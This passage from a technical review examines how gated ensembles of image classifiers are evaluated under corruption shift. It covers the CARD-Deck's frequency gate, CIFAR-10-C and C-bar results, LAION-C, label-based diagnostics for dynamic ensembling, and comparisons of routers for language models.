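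They then took nine simple operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and trained a separate network with each of the $2^9=512$ possible subsets as its augmentation scheme. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked the schemes by distance and by error, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between ordinary photographs.

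Some resemblances are easy to overlook. Solarising, which inverts an image's brightest pixels, brings an augmentation scheme closer to impulse noise, since both introduce odd bright pixels. The Patch Gaussian augmentation adds Gaussian noise to square patches of an image. It is close to glass blur as well as to the noise corruptions, because glass blur randomly shuffles neighbouring pixels.

The CARD-Deck's gate uses a distance of the same form, from the average of a test batch to the nearest stored sample, but it compares frequency spectra instead of network features. The correlations therefore give some support to the gate's premise that, for a given corruption, the training scheme with the nearest sample tends to produce the better network. They also mean that a benchmark's results depend heavily on which corruptions its designers included.

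### The C-bar test sets

To find out how much of the improvement carries over, Mintun and colleagues built test sets from corruptions unlike the original ones:

1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, each at ten severities, by adapting image filters and noise patterns available online. These included warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide part of the image.
2. They assembled many candidate sets, keeping the average error of an ordinarily trained network close to its error on the original benchmark.
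3. They measured how far each corruption moved a candidate set away from the original benchmark, using the distance between average features.
4. They kept the ten corruptions with the largest average effect, at five severities each.

They fixed this procedure before looking at any results for the augmentation methods, so they didn't pick corruptions on which a particular method fails. The table gives plain error rates in per cent:

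| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

AutoAugment is a set of augmentations that an automatic search chose because they gave high accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, training with AugMix removes 59% of the ordinary network's errors on the original corruptions and 41% on the new ones, so most of its benefit carries over to the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian removes 37% and 12%, respectively. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on the original benchmark, but AugMix is four points better on C-bar.

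The new corruptions are about as hard as the original ones for the ordinary network and for networks whose robustness comes mainly from something other than augmentation. Of five such ImageNet models, three had lower error on C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two had higher error, by 0.1 and 1.1 points.

RoHL's networks started from the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment, which had an error of 41.0% on ImageNet-C and 48.3% on ImageNet-C-bar. RoHL also fine-tunes its specialists on noise, blur and contrast change, which all appear in ImageNet-C. So even though RoHL has no gate, its advantage over a pair of ordinary networks may shrink on other kinds of corruption.

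#### What a noise specialist would add on C-bar

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the CARD-Deck only on the original corruptions. However, the separate results for AugMix and Patch Gaussian give an idea of how much a gate could gain on C-bar by choosing between a generalist and a noise specialist. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10-C-bar in per cent:

| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | Patch Gaussian |
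|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise | 42.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Brownish noise | 27.2 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| Checkerboard | 23.3 | 13.4 | 21.6 |
| Circular motion blur | 11.8 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Inverse sparkles | 43.3 | 30.3 | 35.4 |
| Lines | 26.2 | 18.0 | 20.6 |
| Pinch and twirl | 11.3 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Ripple | 21.6 | 12.1 | 21.5 |
| Sparkles | 21.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Chromatic aberration | 42.9 | 19.2 | 59.5 |

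Patch Gaussian beats AugMix only on blue noise, and by less than one point. An oracle gate that picked the better network for each corruption would lower the average error by 0.08 points compared with always using AugMix. A gate would lose that gain if it sent 2% of the images with chromatic aberration (misaligned colour channels) to the Patch Gaussian network.

Training on noise didn't help with every kind of noise. Patch Gaussian did worse than ordinary training on brownish noise, which is strongest at low frequencies.

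The CARD-Deck uses different networks and adds noise to the whole image instead of to patches, so its figures would differ. Its Gaussian networks might also help more in an average than they do alone. But the comparison suggests that the benefit of choosing between these two kinds of specialist depends largely on how many test corruptions resemble Gaussian noise.

### Where the CARD-Deck's gain comes from

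The CARD-Deck has two advantages on Gaussian noise, since its specialist trained on that corruption and its gate stores samples of it. The supplement to the CARD-Deck paper shows how often the gate selected each group and how accurate each kind of network was on its own, which is enough to estimate the gate's effect under each corruption.

The figures below are for ResNet-18 networks with about 80% of their weights removed by learning-rate rewinding. The first three columns come from Diffenderfer and colleagues. The last column estimates the gain of a gated pair over the AugMix network alone, by multiplying the share of images sent to the Gaussian network by that network's advantage over the AugMix network.

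| Corruption | AugMix network (%) | Gaussian network (%) | Sent to Gaussian (%) | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 78.5 | 91.7 | 100 | +13.2 |
| Shot noise | 85.0 | 92.2 | 96.8 | +7.0 |
| Impulse noise | 88.6 | 89.1 | 100 | +0.5 |
| Defocus blur | 95.1 | 87.9 | 11 | −0.8 |
| Glass blur | 81.3 | 81.8 | 100 | +0.5 |
| Motion blur | 93.6 | 83.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zoom blur | 94.2 | 86.7 | 3.8 | −0.3 |
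| Snow | 91.4 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Frost | 90.8 | 88.8 | 61.4 | −1.2 |
| Fog | 93.2 | 79.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 95.2 | 92.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Contrast | 92.1 | 68.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic distortion | 91.7 | 87.5 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Pixelation | 89.4 | 89.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 88.7 | 90.9 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated gains average about 1.25 points. The published gain is 1.1 points, from 89.8% for the AugMix network to 90.9% for the gated pair. The difference could come from rounding, differences between training runs, or the assumption that the images sent to the Gaussian network are no harder than the rest.

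The whole gain comes from Gaussian and shot noise, which together raise the mean over all 15 corruptions by about 1.3 points. The other 13 corruptions lower it by about 0.1 points. If the benchmark had left out Gaussian noise, the estimated gain would be 0.4 points. If it had also left out shot noise, the gated pair would be 0.1 points worse than the AugMix network alone, and without any of the three noise corruptions, it would be 0.2 points worse.

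Heavier pruning makes the result depend even more on noise. With about 95% of the weights removed, the AugMix network is also better on impulse noise and glass blur, but the gate still sends all images with either corruption to the Gaussian network. On the 13 corruptions other than Gaussian and shot noise, the gate would then average about 0.35 points lower than the AugMix network alone.

#### Impulse noise and JPEG compression

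In the 80%-pruned pair, the Gaussian network's advantage falls from 13.2 points on Gaussian noise to 7.2 on shot noise and 0.5 on impulse noise, while the share of images it receives hardly changes. The advantage shrinks mainly because the AugMix network handles impulse noise much better than Gaussian noise. This may be because AugMix's operations include solarising, which Mintun and colleagues found to resemble impulse noise. The spectrum shows that an image is noisy, but not whether the AugMix network has learned to handle that kind of noise.

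On JPEG compression, the gate makes the opposite mistake and never selects the Gaussian network, even though it is the better one. JPEG compression is the only corruption other than noise on which switching to the Gaussian network would help by more than half a point. Compression discards much of an image's fine detail, so a compressed image's spectrum probably looks unlike that of a noisy image. Training on noise may still help because it makes a network rely less on fine detail, which noise covers and compression removes.

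Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledge that a better gate would improve accuracy on frost and JPEG compression. They say the gate typically selects the best-performing kind of network, which is true for most corruptions. But always using the AugMix network would be at least as accurate as the gate on 11 of the 15 corruptions. A noise detector that sent everything else to the AugMix network would do as well as this gate or slightly better.

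#### The same split against plain averaging

The gate's small lead over plain averaging also comes from the noise corruptions. In the deck with two networks of each kind, the plain average of all four has 87.1% accuracy on Gaussian noise. The gate uses only the two Gaussian networks, which together should reach at least the 91.7% that one of them reaches alone. On shot noise, the corresponding figures are 90.5% and about 92.0%. These two corruptions alone should put the gated deck 0.4 points ahead over the whole benchmark.

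The gate's published mean is 91.8%, only 0.1 points above the 91.7% for averaging. On the other 13 corruptions, the gate must therefore be worse than averaging, by about 0.35 points on average. The published means are rounded to one decimal place, but the gate would be more than 0.2 points behind even with the most favourable rounding.

The calculation is indirect, because the supplement gives results for each corruption for the averaged decks but not for the gated ones. The calculation also doesn't cover the best deck, whose networks are wider. For the deck it does cover, a reader who expected no Gaussian or shot noise would do better to average all four networks, if they have enough compute to run them all.

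### The case for the CARD-Deck's design

Noise is a realistic corruption to test. Diffenderfer and colleagues mention low light as a common cause of it, and a camera that works at night will produce many noisy images. For such a camera, a gate that detects noise and switches to a network trained on it is useful, and the two large gains in the table fairly measure that benefit. They are weaker evidence that the gate helps with corruptions in general.

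The deck's designers also warn that methods trained with a single augmentation scheme "might just be getting lucky or overfitting to ...", and they call diverse augmentations critical. Their deck combines two augmentations with very different strengths, AugMix and Gaussian noise. But they chose these two because both were then leading methods on RobustBench, which ranks methods by their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C itself. The test corruptions thus influenced the choice of specialists before the gate was tested.

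They had a better basis for the gate's statistic. They took the reciprocal of the spectrum because the spectra of differently augmented training images were easier to tell apart at high frequencies, which one can check without test corruptions.

They also knew that CIFAR-10-C covers only certain frequencies and combinations of frequencies, so they used the method of Yin and colleagues to test pruned networks on single striped patterns across the whole frequency range. Some kinds of pruning reduced errors at nearly every frequency. This is evidence that pruning helps beyond the benchmark, but they tested individual networks this way, not the gate.

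### One corruption per batch

The benchmark's layout also helps the gate. Diffenderfer and colleagues report the gate's choices separately for each corruption, which implies that every batch of 100 images contained only one corruption. Averaging over a batch helps most when all its images have the same corruption.

Recognising a corruption from a single image is much harder. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) describes a small neural network that predicts an image's corruption type from its Fourier spectrum. Most corruption types have clearly different spectra on average, but the network's accuracy on individual images was only 49% on CIFAR-10-C and 66% on ImageNet-C.

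Those figures are far better than guessing among 15 types. The CARD-Deck's gate has an easier task because it only chooses between two groups, so confusing shot noise with Gaussian noise would do no harm. Still, the figures suggest that the 100% and 0% entries in the routing table depend on the batches.

### Whether Fourier measures predict robustness

A year later, three of the CARD-Deck's designers looked more closely at the link between spectra and robustness in *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022). They studied *effective robustness*, which means doing better on shifted data than a network's accuracy on ordinary data would predict. Their CIFAR-10 networks covered three architectures, several kinds and degrees of pruning, and ordinary, AugMix and Gaussian-noise training. They also studied 66 ImageNet models, half of them versions of CLIP.

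They compared several measurements that might predict accuracy on shifted data. The simplest was accuracy on ordinary data. Two new ones measured how a network responds to changes in an image's frequency content:

1. Take two images and split each into the strengths of its striped patterns and their positions. The positions carry most of the information about edges and shapes.
2. Keep the first image's positions and change its strengths towards those of the second image in 100 small steps. The result looks corrupted, but a person can still tell what it shows.
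3. Record how soon the network's answer changes, and how much its predictions fluctuate along the way.

A robust network should keep its answer for longer and fluctuate less. For the CLIP models, these measurements often explained at least 90% of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differed in pruning, they explained little of the variation on noise and on some of the mid-frequency corruptions. Accuracy on ordinary data also failed to predict results on pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known measurement consistently explains robustness best, or even well.

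They did find that networks tend to be more accurate when the spectrum of their training data is closer to that of the test data, which they call unsurprising. Their examples are AugMix networks on contrast and defocus blur, and Gaussian-noise networks on Gaussian and impulse noise. This supports the gate's basic assumption, but it isn't an independent test because it uses the same two augmentations and benchmark as the CARD-Deck.

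Their own grouping of the corruptions shows that a gate can't reliably choose the better network from the frequency band alone. They subtracted each original image from its corrupted version and computed the spectrum of the difference. This puts JPEG compression in the middle frequencies, along with pixelation, elastic distortion and all four blurs. Within that group, the 80%-pruned AugMix network is better on defocus, motion and zoom blur and on elastic distortion. The Gaussian network is better on JPEG compression and slightly better on glass blur, and the two are tied on pixelation.

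The gate also has less to go on than this analysis did, because at test time it cannot subtract the original image.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10. These images have no added corruption and differ from CIFAR-10 mainly at low frequencies. A gate that depends mostly on high frequencies would probably treat them as ordinary images. That may be the right result, but it would not be based on the frequencies that changed.

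### Overlap in models trained on web images

Newer models raise the same problem on a larger scale. An ordinary ImageNet network is trained mostly on clean photographs, so a blurred test image differs from most of its training data, whereas a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has blur, noise and JPEG compression in its training data already. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web-image dataset LAION-400M and easily found pictures that resemble those in ImageNet-C.

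LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to images, chosen because they are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The other four cover it with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, shift horizontal segments and colours, or lighten and darken alternate squares. To check that these distortions are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, the paper compares each test set with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features. LAION-C was further from LAION, at about 70, than ImageNet-C, at about 40.

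They also took a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and then on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on the exact distortions. The task was to sort objects into 16 broad classes.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
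| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Mean accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. It also shows how much training on the test distortions can raise accuracy, even for a model trained on an enormous variety of pictures.

The effect matters for gates whose specialists start from a web-trained model, because good results on ImageNet-C may show only that the original model had already learned to handle common corruptions. Ramen, described in the previous section, adapts CLIP, which Li and colleagues give as an example of a model whose robustness scores may reflect familiarity with the corruptions. Ramen's comparison with other ways of adapting CLIP is still fair, because they all start from the same model, but it is weaker evidence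 of how well Ramen would handle unfamiliar corruptions.

In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human on most of the new distortions, though people did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Large models can therefore generalise to unusual images, so familiarity doesn't fully explain their performance. An old benchmark may overstate or understate how well they generalise.

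### Tests for dependence on resemblance

The CARD-Deck follows the rule against training on the test images, which dates from the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). But a training augmentation can still produce nearly the same effect as a test corruption. Four further checks would show how much a gate's result depends on this similarity.

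#### Leaving out a family of corruptions

The cheapest check needs no new experiments. If $g_c$ is the gain on corruption $c$ and $F$ is a family of related corruptions, such as the three kinds of noise, the mean gain without that family is

$$G_{-F}=\frac{1}{15-|F|}\sum_{c\notin F}g_c,$$

where $|F|$ is the number of corruptions in the family. For the gated pair in the routing table, this gives −0.2 points without noise, compared with +1.25 for all 15 corruptions. A gain that changes sign when one family is removed depends on that family.

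This check doesn't separate the effects of the specialists' training and the gate's reference set, because both contain Gaussian noise. One could keep the networks trained on Gaussian noise and replace their reference set with images that have a different high-frequency alteration. If accuracy on Gaussian noise fell, the gate would have depended on stored samples of that exact corruption. One could also keep the noisy reference set but use networks trained on something else, which would show how much of the gain comes from the specialists' training.

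#### Dissimilar corruptions

The C-bar sets are ready-made for this purpose and are still in use. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) includes ImageNet-C-bar in experiments on measuring the threat from an image change, and cites the risk of overfitting to specific corruption types.

Mintun and colleagues liken augmentations to the training data in ordinary machine learning and corruptions to the test data, but there are only 15 corruptions and about ten augmentations. They argue that with so few examples, researchers need one set of corruptions for development and a dissimilar set for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for development are too similar to the main 15 to serve as that final test.

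A test of a gate should also measure dissimilarity by the gate's own statistic. Two corruptions can be far apart in a network's features but have similar spectra, so the gate would treat them alike. A good test set would include some corruptions whose spectra are far from every reference set, and others whose spectra are close to one specialist's reference set even though a different specialist performs best on them. JPEG compression is nearly an example of the second kind.

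Compression can change results, especially for high-frequency corruptions, so Mintun and colleagues applied all their corruptions in memory instead of loading saved, compressed files. If only some test images have been compressed, a gate that relies on high frequencies may partly be detecting the file format.

#### Shuffled batches

The third check is to run the same gate on the same images in random order. If accuracy falls well below the published figure, the gate depended on receiving one corruption at a time. On a fully shuffled CIFAR-10-C, the gated pair would act almost like a single network, with about 90% accuracy if the gate selected AugMix and 86% if it selected Gaussian noise.

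Shuffling only within a corruption family would be more informative than shuffling everything. If the gate still works on batches that mix Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, it needs only images with the same general type of corruption, which are easier to obtain in practice than 100 images with exactly the same defect. Running the gate on single images as well would show how much of its accuracy comes from averaging over a batch.

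#### Results for each corruption

An average over all corruption types cannot show which corruptions the experts helped with. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025), which tests a network with 16 experts per mixture layer, describes its ImageNet-C metric as the usual average of this kind.

A useful table for evaluating a gate lists, for each corruption, the accuracy of each specialist, of their plain average and of the gated system, along with the share of images sent to each specialist. Diffenderfer and colleagues published all of these for their ResNet-18 decks except the accuracy of the gated system. Most papers provide less, and the gain can be traced to Gaussian and shot noise only because these figures were published.

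## Checking a gate on labelled data from the new domain

A label-free fallback rule, such as a distance threshold, can detect unusual inputs, but it cannot show whether the gate still beats plain averaging on them. That comparison requires correct labels from the new domain.

### What labels add

If a gate and a plain average give different answers on 80 of 1,000 unlabelled images, their accuracies can differ by at most eight percentage points, because they are both right or both wrong on each of the other 920. The gate could be right on all 80 images or on none of them, so labels are needed to find out how often it is right.

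*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. One can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new domain without labels from it only when the available data and an assumption about the shift together determine $P(y\mid x)$ there. So no label-free method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for classifiers that return a list of plausible labels. They construct two new domains with identical inputs but different labels. A label-free method behaves the same way in both, so lists that are reliable in both must be needlessly long in one. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help, but an assumption can, such as that only the class proportions have changed.

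The number of labels needed depends on what they are used to decide. The method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) often needs fewer than 25 labels to find the best single model, or one within 1% of its accuracy, because it requests labels for the inputs that reveal most about which model is best.

A few labels can also set the weights of a static blend. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) weights each model in proportion to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its total loss on the probe. If the loss counts mistakes, a model with one mistake gets 7.4 times the weight of a model with three. This weighting slightly reduced the error on three regression tasks with mild shifts, but did not improve on equal weights on four datasets with larger real-world shifts. Lee and colleagues suggest that their models may not have covered the behaviour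 those shifts required.

A gate needs more labels than a static blend, because it uses different weights for different inputs.

### Estimating the gain from separate weights

In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) developed a test of whether those extra weights are worth estimating. They trained five regression models, which predict a number instead of a class, on one domain and then froze them. The models were gradient boosting, a random forest, ridge regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour model. In one case, the models learned from white wines and predicted the quality of red ones. In another, they learned from bike rentals in 2011 and predicted those in 2012.

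The probe contains 512 labelled examples from the new domain, of which 205 go to the diagnostic. It works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into eight regions with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a set of centres. This step uses all 512 inputs but no labels.
2. Split the 205 labelled examples into five parts, and set one part aside.
3. On the other four parts, fit a static blend, and a regional blend with separate weights for each region. A region with fewer than five labelled examples uses the static weights.
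4. Measure both blends' squared errors on the part set aside.
5. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, then do the whole procedure twice more with new splits.

The regional blend is a similarity gate, since the nearest centre determines the weights. Unlike the CARD-Deck's gate, it uses labels to learn how much weight to give each model in each region.

The diagnostic is the static blend's error minus the regional blend's error, averaged over the 15 parts:

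$$\widehat D=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{r=1}^{3}\sum_{q=1}^{5}\frac{1}{|I_{rq}|}\sum_{i\in I_{rq}}\Big[\big(y_i-\hat f_{\text{static}}^{(-rq)}(x_i)\big)^2-\big(y_i-\hat f_{\text{regional}}^{(-rq)}(x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I_{rq}$ is part $q$ in repetition $r$, and the superscript $(-rq)$ marks a blend fitted without that part. A positive value favours the regional blend. This way of separating fitting from measurement is called *cross-fitting*.

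Without cross-fitting, the regional blend's best fit to the labelled data is always at least as good as the static blend's, because it can use the static blend's weights in every region. It also has 32 free weights, compared with four for the static blend, and only about 20 labelled examples per region to set them. If two models are equally good in a region, one will usually look better on those 20 examples by chance. Fitting will give that model more weight, and the result will appear as a gain in an in-sample comparison.

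#### How well the diagnostic predicted gains

Zhou and Lin compared the diagnostic with the realised gain, which is the difference between the two blends' errors on separate test data. The table gives rank correlations over 12 pairs of dataset and shift:

| Quantity computed from the probe | Correlation with realised gain |
|---|---|
| Cross-fitted difference | 0.98 |
| Severity of the shift | 0.66 |
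| Variation in error between regions | 0.55 |
| Advantage of the locally best model | 0.47 |
| In-sample difference | 0.36 |
| Disagreement between the models | 0.02 |

A severe shift is therefore only a moderate sign that a gate will help, and disagreement between models is no sign at all. Zhou and Lin had recorded in advance that they expected no gain on gas-turbine emissions, but the diagnostic was positive and the realised gain was the largest of the 12.

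The correlation of 0.98 is not very surprising, because the diagnostic estimates the same difference as the realised gain, using the same regions and data from the same domain. The useful finding is that 205 labels were enough to rank these cases. The evidence is weakened because five of the 12 pairs were also used to develop the method. Adding four more pairs lowered the correlation to 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.00.

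The diagnostic showed a more serious weakness on one of those four, where the task was to predict how often people share news articles online. Its value was slightly below zero, which correctly indicated that regional weights should not be used, but not how much harm they would do. They raised the squared error by 7.13 times the variance of the training values.

### When separate weights help

To find out what produces a gain, Zhou and Lin added artificial errors to the models' predictions of bike rentals. They varied whether the errors differed between eight hidden regions and whether one model escaped them. These are the reductions in squared error compared with a static blend:

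| Artificial errors | No model spared | One model spared |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every region | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Different between regions | 0.000 | 0.091 |

A gate helps only when the shift is uneven and a different model stays accurate in each region. Making the errors larger increased the gain only when both conditions held. If the same model stays accurate everywhere, a static blend can give it most of the weight, and if every model gets equally worse, reweighting them achieves little.

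Making the original models more varied reduced the possible gain from regional weights from 0.146 to 0.111. The variety helped both kinds of blend, but the static one more. Differences between specialists are therefore a reason to combine them, but not necessarily to choose among them.

The gain also grew with the number of labels. It was almost zero with 64, modest with 128 and substantial with 256, and with 1,024 it reached 0.098 out of a possible 0.12 or so. The diagnostic used 40% of every probe, which left only about 77 labels for the weights and the final check at a probe size of 128, and about 154 at 256.

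### A selector that must beat the static blend

The diagnostic covers only one kind of gate. Zhou and Lin therefore built a selector that compares several alternatives with the static blend, using the 307 labels that the diagnostic leaves over:

1. Fit the static blend and six alternatives on 215 labelled examples.
2. On the other 92, calculate each alternative's improvement $d_i$, which is the static blend's squared error on example $i$ minus the alternative's.
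3. Take the alternative with the highest average improvement, $\bar d$.
4. Use it only if its lower confidence bound is above zero. Otherwise, keep the static blend.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of the improvements, the bound is

$$\bar d-2.42\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{92}}.$$

The factor would be about 1.66 for a single alternative. It is larger here because the best of six will often look good by luck.

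For example, suppose the best alternative reduces the squared error by 0.03 on average. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the bound is $0.03-0.025=0.005$, and the selector uses the alternative. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the bound is $0.03-0.038=-0.008$, and the selector keeps the static blend. It would then take about 150 labelled examples for the same average improvement to give a positive bound.

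Five of the six alternatives depend on the input, including a regional blend whose weights stay closer to the static ones, a blend whose weights vary smoothly with the input, and a small neural gate. The sixth, *affine stacking*, ignores the input but allows negative weights, weights that don't add up to one, and a constant correction. It shows whether an apparent gain from gating comes from correcting the overall level or scale of the predictions.

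In 36 runs on the original 12 pairs, the selector replaced the static blend 22 times. In half of those replacements it chose affine stacking, which doesn't use a gate. It chose the smooth blend ten times and the regional blend once.

Zhou and Lin then finalised the selector before downloading four new datasets, and ran it three times on each. It matched or improved on the static blend in all 12 runs. In ten, it kept the static blend, so the error was necessarily the same. In the other two, both on bike rentals in Seoul, it chose the smooth blend and cut the error by 11% and 16%. The diagnostic had been near zero on this dataset, so one kind of gate can help where another doesn't.

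The rejections are stronger evidence for the check. Without the check, using the alternatives would have raised the error in 40 of 72 cases. In one run on the news articles, the selector rejected the smooth blend, whose error was 30 times that of the static blend.

#### Limits of the method

Zhou and Lin's probe and test examples come from the same shuffled data. For bike rentals in 2012, the probe therefore includes days from throughout the year, mixed with the test days. A real user might have labels from January and need predictions for December. If the domain keeps changing, the user has to collect new labels and repeat the check.

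The bound is also approximate, because it relies on 92 examples being representative of the errors. An alternative that fails rarely but badly may look safe in a sample this small.

The experiments cover only regression, mostly on tables of measurements. The same bound could work for classification, with an improvement of 1 when only the gate is right, −1 when only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise, but detecting a small gain would take many labels. Suppose only the gate or only the baseline is right on 4% of images, and the gate's overall accuracy is 0.2 percentage points higher, which is about its lead over averaging in some CARD-Decks. Even with a single gate to test, the bound would need about 27,000 labelled images to rise above zero. A gate that makes one choice for 100 images might need still more, because images that share a choice are not independent tests of it.

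### Checking on training data alone

*MOTIF* (Jang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for new labels by imitating a domain shift within the training data. The main task is to predict the bandgap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, of layered crystals called perovskites. Organic molecules called spacers separate the layers. Jang and colleagues divided 753 compounds into six families by spacer and tested on each family after training on the other five.

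A language model first sorts the spacers in nine ways, for example by size or by flexibility. For each way of sorting, the system trains a predictor on features whose relation to the bandgap is stable across the groups. It then leaves out one group at a time, trains on the rest and measures the error on the missing group. If $f_k^{(-g)}$ is predictor $k$ trained without group $g$, $\mathcal D_g$ is that group's data and $\mathcal E_k$ is the set of groups, the score is

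$$\mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E_k|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal E_k}\mathrm{MAE}\big(f_k^{(-g)},\mathcal D_g\big),$$

where MAE is the average absolute error. The system admits a predictor only if its score beats that of a baseline trained without any sorting. The final prediction is the median of the admitted predictors, or the baseline if none passes.

The table gives the mean error over the six families, in electronvolts:

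| Rule | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.122 |
| Predictor chosen separately for each compound | 0.114 |
| Plain average of the predictors | 0.112 |
| Median of the admitted predictors | 0.111 |
| Oracle choice for each family | 0.100 |

The check adds little, because plain averaging already achieves about 90% of the improvement over the baseline, and choosing separately for each compound does worse than averaging.

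MOTIF had a higher error than the baseline on two families. On short-chain spacers its error was 0.128, against 0.123 for the baseline. On a mixed group of unusual spacers it was 0.119, against 0.105, although most of the predictors had passed the check. Leaving out training groups is a good test only if the new domain differs from the training data much as those groups differ from one another. For image specialists, the equivalent test would leave out one family of corruptions at a time, which would give little information about performance on a corruption unlike any of them.

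A more cautious version of MOTIF mixes the best predictor with the baseline. It reduced the error by 3% to 6% on all four additional materials datasets, whereas the median rule was slightly worse than the baseline on one of them.

### Comparisons for judging a gate

Both studies show how much a result depends on the baseline. A fair evaluation of a gate needs six comparisons, alongside tests on dissimilar corruptions:

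| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | Is it worth using several models? |
| Plain averaging | Is choosing better than combining everything? |
| Static blend | Do the weights need to depend on the input? |
| Random gate | Are the choices better than chance? |
| Oracle gate | How much could perfect selection gain? |
| Equal running cost | Would the same computation do more elsewhere? |

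A random gate uses each specialist as often as the real gate does but ignores the input. Suppose specialist A is 80% accurate, B is 90% accurate, and the real gate sends 40% of inputs to A. The random gate would be right on $0.4\times80+0.6\times90=86\%$ of inputs. If the real gate reaches 88%, its choices are better than chance, but always using B would reach 90%.

*Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares four open-source routers for language models with always using a cheap, mid-range or strong model. On three of four benchmarks, a fixed choice matched or beat every router. The strongest model did best on one benchmark and the cheapest on another, so a user would need some labels to know which model to use.

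The labels used to check a gate or set a static blend should be separate from the test data. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) shows that the usual confidence intervals are invalid when the same examples are used both to pick the best model and to compare it with the oracle. With eight models on MMLU, the oracle was 30.7 points ahead of the best single model. The usual interval for this lead was 25.5 to 36.2 points, and a valid one was 18.1 to 42.6.

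An oracle can also have a lead over the best single model that no gate could achieve. If two models guess independently on yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time and an oracle is right 75% of the time, but nothing in the question indicates which guess is correct. On the four benchmarks that Shihab and colleagues used, the best router that decided before seeing any answers gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over the best single model, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's lead. After allowing for the choice among eleven policies, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero on any benchmark. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), with 33 models and 21 datasets, also reports a large gap between routers and the oracle, and finds that several routers don't reliably beat a simple baseline.

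Running cost matters because a gate is often meant to save computation. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial routers in 14 settings with a random choice between two well-chosen models, in proportions that matched the router's average cost. No router beat the random choice, and the shortfall ranged from 1.0 to 10.5 points. The routers still did not beat it when it used only models available to them, so newer models in the baseline don't explain the result.

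Wang and colleagues then built a router that sends harder questions to the stronger of the same two models, but it also did no better than random choice at equal cost. A system that runs three of its six networks on each image can be tested in the same way, by comparing it with an average of three networks fixed in advance and an average of three drawn at random.
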